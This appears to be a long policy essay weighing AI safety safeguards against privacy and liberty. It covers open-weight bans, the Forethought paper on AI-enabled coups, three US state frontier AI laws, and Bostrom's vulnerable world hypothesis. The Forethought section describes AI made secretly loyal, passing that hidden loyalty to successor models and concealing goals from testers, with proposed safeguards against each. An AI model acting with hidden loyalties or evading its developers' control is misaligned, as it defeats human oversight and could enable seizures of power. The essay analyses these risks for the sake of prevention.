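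The AI 2040 scenario includes a ban on advanced open-weight models. In the discussion below the *AI 2040* critique, one commenter doubted that the ban would reduce privacy much, because few people run models at home and the US government can already, in theory, spy on conversations with models that run on large companies' servers. The critic replied that open weights also let medium-sized companies run AI on their own machines and let small providers compete by offering more privacy. He compared open weights to strong encryption, which helps even people who do not use it. As long as a fair number of people use encryption, using it does not mark anyone as suspicious, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to it.

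Another commenter pointed out that the government now has to go through a company to get someone's conversations, and needs good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. It could lie about its reasons, but it would have to lie to a third party. If officials had direct access to the hardware, they could bypass the company.

Open weights could also do terrible harm, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. A commenter expected terrorists to engineer pandemics if open-weight models remained legal. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that defences might be good enough by then. The same author said that the plan could still work without the ban and with a much larger share of AI use kept private. That is a large concession from a supporter of monitoring, because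 it implies that some of the most intrusive parts of the plan may be optional if the world builds the defences in time. The critic thought open-weight models were unlikely to remain legal in any case, but saw no reason to stop defending them.

### The version that governments would build

Supporters of safeguards often describe schemes that reveal very little, such as a device that reports only the size of a training run. Opponents reply that the scheme governments actually build may reveal much more. The private version may depend on unfinished research, and few people inside government have a reason to insist on it because it gives officials less information than a more intrusive one would. Monitoring could also become more intrusive over time. If developers learned to train large models on scattered computers connected over the internet, watching a few big data centres would no longer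 be enough.

The *AI 2040* critique makes this objection to the scenario's Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China that would let governments monitor nearly all AI computing. The plan promises not to retain some consumers' conversations. It has elaborate arrangements to keep either country from abandoning the deal, including each country's power to destroy the other's compute, but the critic found nothing comparable to make either government keep its promise on privacy. Each country has a strong interest in checking that its rival is not secretly building dangerous AI, but little interest in whether the rival reads its own citizens' messages. The critic therefore expects governments to drop the privacy protections and keep the rest of the deal.

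A commenter turned this into a general argument. For any Plan X that deals with the dangers of AI without concentrating power, there is a Plan X\* that differs only in giving more power to those who carry it out. For example, if Plan X is Plan A with its privacy promise, Plan X\* is Plan A without it. The governments and companies in charge would be better off under X\*, so they would choose it. Rivalry between them would not protect the public, because they could bargain with each other and leave everyone else out.

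If this argument always worked, it would rule out nearly every limit on government. A police force that needs warrants is very similar to one that does not, and some officers would surely prefer the second kind. Warrants survive because people outside the police, including judges, defence lawyers and voters, can punish attempts to do without them. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that it had not carried out a search, and it lost. The commenter accepted that an alert public could in theory insist on the better plan, but was very pessimistic about American voters doing so.

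One of the scenario's authors also replied that several governments sharing control, some of them democratic, would be far less bad than one global dictator, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives. Plan A would make AI research public, so more companies in more countries could build leading models, and citizens could see more of how companies train models and how governments regulate them. But the critic found little in the plan about how the governments sharing control would settle disputes over what to prohibit, apart from bargaining and threats. It is hard to be confident that these governments would protect privacy when they found it inconvenient.

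Some safeguards are much closer to tools of state control than others. If a monitoring system receives every conversation in readable form and only a policy forbids officials to store them, a single secret order could turn it into mass surveillance. If the equipment cannot read conversations, officials would have to replace it in many data centres, which would take time and give outsiders a chance to notice. The near-twin argument is therefore a serious objection to safeguards that collect sensitive data and rely on promises about its use. It is much weaker against a compute threshold or a count of chips, though even these give officials some control over who can build AI.

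### Resilience instead of restriction

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting access to AI also makes society more fragile. They use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open weights. Such policies reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect all of those products. The policies can also fail suddenly if someone leaks a model or a hostile state learns to train its own. Since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, enforcement would require extraordinary international cooperation.

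Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents even if dangerous people have capable AI. They use the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. When a model is asked to write an email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for a scam or for ordinary marketing. Email providers have more context, so defences work better in their systems. The same approach to disease would include early detection of outbreaks and faster production of vaccines, and none of these measures requires the state to decide who may own a model.

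Resilience measures can intrude on privacy, however. An email filter scans everybody's messages, and a system for detecting outbreaks may need health records. These measures still have one advantage for liberty over licensing, because they do not give officials a veto over a general-purpose technology.

Patel reaches a similar position by comparing AI to the industrial revolution. Industry made chemical weapons and aerial bombing possible, and free societies responded by restricting particular weapons and uses, without giving the state control of every factory. He would ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass separate laws to stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance. But the state can enforce a ban on uses only by punishing people after the harm or by monitoring users beforehand. Punishment may be enough for fraud and most hacking, since victims can usually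 recover, but it is clearly not enough for an engineered pandemic. To stop the attacker beforehand, the police would have to learn what people were doing with their models, which could mean watching far more people than under a rule that applied to a dozen developers. Taken far enough, that reasoning leads to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone.

Much also depends on how fast AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and they acknowledge that nonproliferation is more attractive to people who expect superintelligence. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.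 This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about how slowly people and institutions adopt new technology. But hospitals and software companies are among those slow institutions, and attackers can strike before they adopt better defences.

Government control is also easier to justify if only one company can build the most powerful systems. Patel says that if a single organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, it should not be a private company. He opposes government control partly because he expects many companies to compete. A licensing system expensive enough to drive most of them out would help create a monopoly, which by his reasoning should not be left in private hands.

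## The case that safeguards protect liberty

Critics of AI safety laws usually compare them with the freedom people have now. Defenders reply that this freedom may not last without safeguards, because a catastrophe, a coup or a monopoly over AI could end it. They also point out that existing laws mostly require oversight of a few large companies.

### Preventing an emergency

Suppose a terrorist used AI to engineer a disease that killed a hundred thousand people. The government might restrict travel, search homes without warrants and monitor everyone's use of AI in case of a second attack, and frightened voters might well support it. A safeguard that prevented the attack would also spare people those measures.

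Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that society could deal with a biological attack after it began, because a disease spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment take a lot of organisation. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which are less likely to kill people and which defenders may be able to keep up with. Emergencies can also loosen the limits on a government's own AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a head of state might respond to a pandemic by rushing AI into government under emergency powers, with little outside scrutiny.

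A simple formula shows what the prevention argument assumes. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the safeguard, and q the chance with it. Let L be the freedom people would lose in the government's response without the safeguard, and M what they would lose in the response with it. Let c be the freedom that the safeguard costs in ordinary times. The safeguard leaves people freer on average if

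pL − qM > c

Nobody can measure freedom this precisely, but the formula identifies four things that must be true:

1. AI has a real chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody restrains it.
2. The safeguard makes a catastrophe much less likely, even though some dangerous models may be foreign or already published.
3. The government would respond to a catastrophe with severe restrictions, and would be slow to lift them.
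4. The safeguard does not make that response much harsher.

A safeguard against catastrophe could make the government's response to one harsher. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3%, and the response would take away 100 units of freedom on an invented scale. The expected loss falls from 5 units to 3, so the safeguard is worth having if it takes away less than 2 units in ordinary times. But suppose it includes a system for reading everyone's conversations with AI, which a frightened government would turn on its critics, raising the loss from the response to 170 units. The expected loss of freedom is then 5.1 units, more than without the safeguard, even though a catastrophe is less likely.

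The argument can also justify too much, because almost any restriction seems worthwhile if the feared loss is large enough. Amodei rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, partly because he thinks it provokes a backlash. He would start by making companies disclose more and add stricter rules only as evidence of danger grows. He thinks the time for a targeted law on biological weapons may be near, however. This is a sensible way to apply the prevention argument, because the more burdensome a safeguard is, the more harm it should have to prevent.

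### When rulers no longer need people to obey

Even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders and clerks to process paperwork, and some may refuse. Boaz Barak worried that AI would remove this check on surveillance. Forethought argues that it could also remove the check on seizing power. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but a plotter with an army of machines would not have to persuade anyone.

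The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning political strategy. It identifies three dangers:

1. **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey presidential orders. If nobody had specified what the AI should do when an order was illegal, it might comply.
2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train AI to serve them while it appeared to serve the army or the public.
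3. **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could have much more capable AI than anyone else, and use it to outmanoeuvre or hack everyone who might stop them.

Secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. The head of an AI company might replace most of its researchers with AI that follows instructions, then order it to make the next model secretly loyal to the boss. That model would do the same to its successors, and eventually the armed forces would buy systems that those successors designed. Military testers may find nothing, because the company's AI would be better than theirs. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still crude and easy to detect.

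These dangers could lead to a coup in several ways, and the paper proposes safeguards against each:

| Route to power | How it would work | Safeguards proposed by Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader, even when the orders are illegal | Train the AI to follow the law; divide control among several officials |
| Hidden loyalty | A developer's secret allegiance reaches the army's AI | Audit models and their training data; use several independent suppliers |
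| Hacking | A small group with superior AI takes over the army's machines | Use advanced hacking AI to secure important systems first |
| Secret build-up | AI and robots design and make weapons without human staff who might talk | Put weapons research under close government oversight |
| Conventional takeover | A leader uses AI for propaganda, legal strategy and selective prosecution | Share AI strategy tools widely; forbid partisan use of government AI |

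A few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter would not need to control the whole army. A leader could also dismantle a democracy without military AI, for example by replacing an electoral commission's staff with software that follows the leader's orders.

Human refusal has never been a very reliable check. Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded with the help of human soldiers. AI that consistently refused illegal orders might protect democracy better than soldiers do. But it would have to judge what was legal, and Forethought warns that a leader could use other AI to write convincing legal excuses. Dwarkesh Patel feared that officials would call a model that refused unconstitutional orders an "autonomy risk". A law meant to prevent coups would have to protect such refusals explicitly.

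Most of Forethought's proposed safeguards apply to generals, politicians and AI executives, so they have little effect on ordinary people's privacy. The main exception is its proposal that AI companies log how people use their models and review the logs for suspicious patterns. A single conversation may not reveal a coup plot, because the request can look like lobbying or routine security work. Reviewing logs makes sense when the users are a company's own staff or government agencies. If companies did the same for the public, they would be storing the private conversations that zero data retention is meant to keep them from storing.

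Restricting access to AI can also help a plotter. If a company withholds dangerous abilities from the public and most of its staff, its chief executive or the president may still demand full access. Forethought would therefore share strategy tools with the public where that is safe, and otherwise with a wide range of staff, auditors, legislators and officials. It would avoid a single national AI project unless one was necessary to reduce other risks. This argument partly supports Jeremy Howard's complaint that licensing would leave a few organisations with enormous power.

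### Amodei on autocracies with AI

Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries that are already autocratic. Their governments need people to carry out repression, and there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. AI would have no such limits. It could search billions of conversations for disloyalty, and perhaps list everyone who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so. Swarms of armed drones could follow individual citizens. AI companions could reshape the opinions of people who had used them for years.

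He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that a few people could operate an army with them, leaving too few "fingers on the button". He also argues that rivalry between states would not protect their citizens, because several powers could keep one another in check while each repressed its own population.

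Amodei wants the United States and its allies to withhold advanced chips from China and to use AI in their own defence. At home, he would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He notes that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new civil-liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

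His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in part of this plan, because it provides AI to US defence and intelligence agencies and chip restrictions hold back its Chinese competitors. He may still be right about autocracies, and he says AI companies, including by implication his own, need close watching. But his plan gives democratic governments many of the tools he fears. If agencies receive those tools before Congress passes the limits on their use, citizens will be exposed to the risk without protection.

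### What the three state laws require

Whether safety laws lead to surveillance of ordinary people depends on their wording. Three US states have passed laws aimed at the most advanced AI. The first was *California SB 53* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026.

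All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Most of the duties, and the main penalties, fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws also define "catastrophic risk", one of the phrases Patel considered dangerously vague. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

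- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An official could not easily stretch this definition to cover a chatbot that criticised tariffs. The official might argue that a model that refused an order had evaded its user's control, but the definition would cover the refusal only if it also threatened mass casualties or enormous damage.

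Large developers must publish a safety framework, which describes how they test for dangerous abilities, protect their models from theft and respond to incidents. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They do not need the state's approval to release it. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Already required | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
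| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| Statement of ownership | Not required | Every two years | Every year from January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty for main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

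*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two laws. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings.

None of the laws requires a company to monitor its users, keep their conversations or check who they are, and none stops a private person from downloading an open-weight model. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include an individual, so in theory someone could become a frontier developer alone. But performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Someone who adapts a published model at home is not a frontier developer in California or New York, because those definitions count only the compute that person has used or intends to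 use.

The laws still affect some private people. In New York and Illinois, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. An incident report could also identify a user. The states must anonymise incidents in their annual summaries, but the laws do not require companies to remove names from the original reports. Officials may pass those reports to other government bodies, and the public has no right to see them.

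Published frameworks could affect many more people, because the laws could turn voluntary monitoring into a legal duty. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework promises to scan users' messages for requests for help with weapons could face a penalty for stopping. It could end that duty by revising the framework, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

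The state laws may also expand. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements for developers without new legislation, and California's legislators wrote that smaller companies' models might become dangerous enough to need further legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft would replace them and add federal controls. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This blocking power would give officials the kind of veto that the state laws avoid.

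The state laws show that narrow safeguards can place little burden on citizens, but their narrow scope also limits how much they protect freedom. All three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The laws would do little to restrain an agency that used AI for mass surveillance within the law.

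These rules offer only limited protection against a coup. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, but a model secretly loyal to a company's chief executive might not count as deceiving the company. Forethought complained in 2025 that no law required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. Large developers in California now have to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

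### What might happen without safeguards

Forethought gives several reasons to expect fewer leading AI companies in future. The paper cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by early 2027, which few organisations can afford. After that, a developer can serve extra customers cheaply, so the industry has features of a natural monopoly. AI that speeds up AI research could also help the leader pull further ahead. A government worried about spies or terrorists might also merge the leading projects under its own control. If any of this happened, people who had rejected public safeguards could end up depending on a powerful company or state.

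Patel expects many companies to keep competing. The *International AI Safety Report* gives him some support, since it put closed models only a short time ahead of open-weight ones. Forethought answers that a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI research accelerated. The argument therefore depends on whether the leader will pull ahead faster than competitors can copy its advances, and the current number of competitors cannot settle that.

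Even if a monopoly is likely, not every safeguard would help to prevent it. Forethought lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors as one way a leading project could keep its advantage. Audits and shared access, by contrast, could make a leading project easier to check.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon sharpened the debate over government control of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had wanted government control of AI "is now opposed to government control of AI". Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for public oversight of AI, replied that it matters how a government uses that control. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers. In his view, people can consistently want safety standards for AI and oppose an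 attempt to force a company to assist with domestic mass surveillance.

Wiblin's example answers the charge of hypocrisy, but not Patel's warning about abuse. Legislators cannot know who will hold a power in ten years. The corrupt fire chief is fairly easy to stop because the law gives the chief's power a clear purpose and separately forbids bribery. Abuse of a vague power over AI would be much harder to prove. Wiblin accepts that the details matter, and suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor.

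Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that no government would let a private company build something as powerful as AI on its own terms. Wiblin agrees that powerful governments may well behave this way, but denies that this makes it acceptable. Defenders of safeguards see Thompson's prediction as a reason to pass laws early. They argue that if the state will claim power over AI anyway, citizens are better off if a legislature has already defined that power and courts can review it.

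Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, objected that elected leaders, not company executives, should regulate the armed forces. Wiblin thinks this objection could justify ending a contract, but not punishing a company that refuses the government's terms. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported companies' restrictions on military use of AI as said the military should use it however it wants. Public support makes such restrictions more legitimate, although voters cannot remove the executives who set them.

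### Forecasts and weak enforcement

The arguments about catastrophes, coups and monopolies all rely on forecasts. Forethought says that AI-enabled coups would require much more capable AI than existed in 2025, and most of the military routes it describes also require armies to have deployed autonomous systems widely. Amodei acknowledges that his concerns could prove moot. Waiting for proof is risky, because a successful coup might be impossible to reverse. But restrictions reduce freedom as soon as they take effect, even if the danger never arrives. This favours safeguards that do little harm if the forecasts are wrong.

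A leader could also remove safeguards before seizing power. Forethought accepts this, but expects some safeguards to stay in place because a government cannot change an AI supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic suggests that this protection is weaker than Forethought expected. Wiblin notes that OpenAI and xAI were offering the government looser terms, so an agency could switch suppliers. Using several suppliers makes secret loyalties less dangerous, but it also helps the government find one that will accept its conditions.

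Safeguards that place little burden on the public may not prevent much harm. The state laws let developers write their own frameworks, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Even under stricter rules, an attacker might use a foreign open-weight model. After an attack, people would have to live under both the safeguards and the emergency powers. If the safeguards had included monitoring of users, the police would already have a system for watching them.

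## The case for universal surveillance with the watchers watched

Laws for monitoring a few large companies would do little to stop one person with an open-weight model and a home laboratory. If such a person could kill millions, the only way to catch them in time might be to watch everybody. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worked out when that would be necessary and what it might look like. Two decades earlier, the science-fiction writer David Brin had argued that people could stay free under general surveillance if they could also watch the authorities. The two ideas are harder to combine than they look, because Bostrom's system would be hard to open to public view.

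### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, not careful policy.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the easy method secret for long, because he would have had to tell colleagues why they should stop publishing. If the government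 had banned nuclear physics, students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities are destroyed, and governments then confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informants, raids and constant monitoring.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population. The default condition has three features:

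1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly condemns the act.
2. **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual".

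He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Global governance |
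| 2b | Very many people each do slight harm because it pays | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution, which helps only a little |

The argument for watching everyone rests mainly on Type 1 vulnerabilities. Domestic surveillance would do little about Type 2a, and Bostrom notes that it might make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones have depended on states with strong control over their populations.

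A Type 1 weapon can be very easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a germ that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, since al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He finds it plausible that no punishment would deter some fraction of people larger than one in a million, which is more than 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion.

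Bostrom first considers less intrusive remedies. He argues that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research would buy time, but would not be enough if defences never caught up. Reducing the number of would-be attackers would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. Suppose the number needed could fall in any of six consecutive tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, all equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a shift of three-tenths of a range on a logarithmic scale, so it would prevent devastation in 5% of cases. With three ranges instead of six, it would prevent devastation in 10%.

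That leaves policing and global governance. The policing would have to be worldwide, because someone in a single country without it could release a germ that killed billions. Bostrom compares a state that refused such policing to protect its citizens' privacy, even one with otherwise admirable institutions, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, which software interprets in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most rooms and vehicles. Encrypting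 messages would be pointless, because the cameras could see what people typed and read. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways officials could use such a system.

To protect privacy, the system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom adds in a note that the software could send each suspicious clip, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, it would produce 8.2 million false alarms, and everyone on Earth would have to judge a clip every ten days on average.

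Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year would take less than 1% of world output, and it might save money overall by reducing crime. At the 2026 price in Dwarkesh Patel's figures for security cameras, analysing one frame a second from a single camera on each tag would cost about $3,150 per person per year. That cost would drop to $140 in less than two years if prices fell as fast as Patel assumes, or in about five years at the slower rate Du found for the cheapest models. Sound, extra cameras and human officers would add to the cost.

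### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that if the urn contains black balls of the first type, general protection against them requires extremely effective preventive policing. He treats this as one reason for more surveillance, whose strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. His argument supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, which does not include watching for dissent.

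He lists many of the dangers himself. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. People who thought everything was on the record might become cautious and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

Bostrom argues that governments may not be able to wait for clear evidence of a black ball before building such a dangerous system, because the warning could come only hours or days ahead and the system would take years to build. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any future ruler to use. The design could reduce that danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system ran, and by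 showing each official only the information they needed.

He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This resembles the argument for passing AI laws early, but those laws can limit powers that officials would claim anyway, whereas an early panopticon would give officials a new power.

### How likely a black ball is

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, Catherine Brewer (2022) doubts that many people both want a global catastrophe and could cause one. Terrorists with political goals may settle for something less, so governments can bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less competent. Terrible things already seem fairly easy to do, yet they seldom happen. Brewer infers that such attacks are harder than they look, that would-be attackers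 are less capable than people fear, or that existing precautions work better than people think.

Bostrom gives no data for his figure of one in a million, so the objection has some force, though how much depends on the weapon. If devastation required thousands of separate bombings, it would take thousands of willing bombers. But if a single release of a germ were enough, and only one person in 100 million would do it, the world would still have 82 such people.

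Defences may also keep pace with weapons, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope in their argument for resilience. Strictly, a weapon that ordinary defences could stop would not be a black ball, so this objection challenges Bostrom's hypothesis rather than what he says would follow if it were true. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, is pessimistic because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, so protection against germs alone would not be enough.

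Evidence is unlikely to settle the matter. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) observes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about all possible future technologies. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd to them until they knew a good deal of chemistry. Someone could then easily start a fire that spread across the planet, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it. He also points out that danger depends on circumstances as well as physics. For instance, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on the immunity people already have.

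Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's idea the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and complains that many technologists assume it without argument. In a later talk, Nielsen (2025) applied the same concern to artificial superintelligence. He argued that the fundamental danger is the power it would give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, rather than a rogue system escaping control. If he is right, even a perfectly obedient AI could leave the world vulnerable.

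### A tyranny that might never end

Brewer then supposes that the officials are honest, the technology works almost perfectly, the public has agreed to the surveillance, and it covers the whole world. Even then, people might be less willing to explore unpopular ideas, and governments that trusted the system might neglect other defences. If the officials were dishonest, someone who could no longer build a weapon could try to take control of the surveillance instead.

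Such a tyranny might also be permanent. A catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's threshold would leave 85% of humanity alive and perhaps able to rebuild, whereas a world government that made everyone wear a camera might leave nobody able to organise resistance. Suppose the two outcomes are equally bad, and the panopticon cuts the chance of devastation from 10% to 1%. It would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than nine percentage points, even before counting what people lost in daily life. Bostrom says some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, but nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to show that he is right.

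Nielsen doubts that any benefit would justify living under such a system, but he does not want to dismiss surveillance altogether. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet the harm to individuals has been surprisingly small. He would like to know why, and whether designers could create "provably beneficial surveillance" that suppressed catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He sees obvious room for improvement, which encourages him, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among parties with different motives.

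The comparison with Apple offers limited reassurance, however, because a worldwide system could arrest people and would have no competitor. Apple cannot imprison anyone, and it faces courts and competitors that the Stasi never faced.

### Watching the watchers

David Brin begins his book *The Transparent Society* (1998) with two imaginary cities, both full of cameras. In the first, only the police can see the pictures. In the second, anyone can, and the police are on camera too. Brin thinks the cameras are coming in any case, so real communities will have to choose between these cities. Libarynth's *A Transparent Society (and its discontents)* reproduces the passage in which he asks, "Who will ultimately control the cameras?"

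In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Bruce Schneier (2008) replies that mutual exposure is fair only between people of roughly equal power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but you gain nothing comparable by seeing the officer's card. Schneier suggests thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent on the information they receive. Suppose your exponent is 1, the officer's is 2, and you each have 10 units of information. You get 10 units of value and the officer gets 100. If the information doubles on both sides, you get 20 and the officer gets 400, so the gap between you grows from 90 to 380.

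Schneier therefore wants openness to apply mainly to those in power. In 2005, New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. Schneier would put cameras in interrogation rooms and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but he opposes warrantless surveillance of the public.

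Brin answers in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrecy also gives more to people who already have power. He doubts that transparency can be imposed only on elites, because elites would decide who counted as one and would exploit every exception. He asks for a single case in history in which elites let others take away their ability to watch. Citizens can increase their own power by joining pressure groups and by setting powerful institutions against each other, such as regulators against companies.

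Brin also denies that openness would end privacy. He gives the example of a restaurant, where diners can see one another and so notice anyone who leans over to eavesdrop. If paper screens separated the tables, snoops could listen through them unobserved. But shame deters diners from eavesdropping because they are roughly equals. Schneier finds no such equality between citizens and the state, and citizens' disapproval would not shame an intelligence agency.

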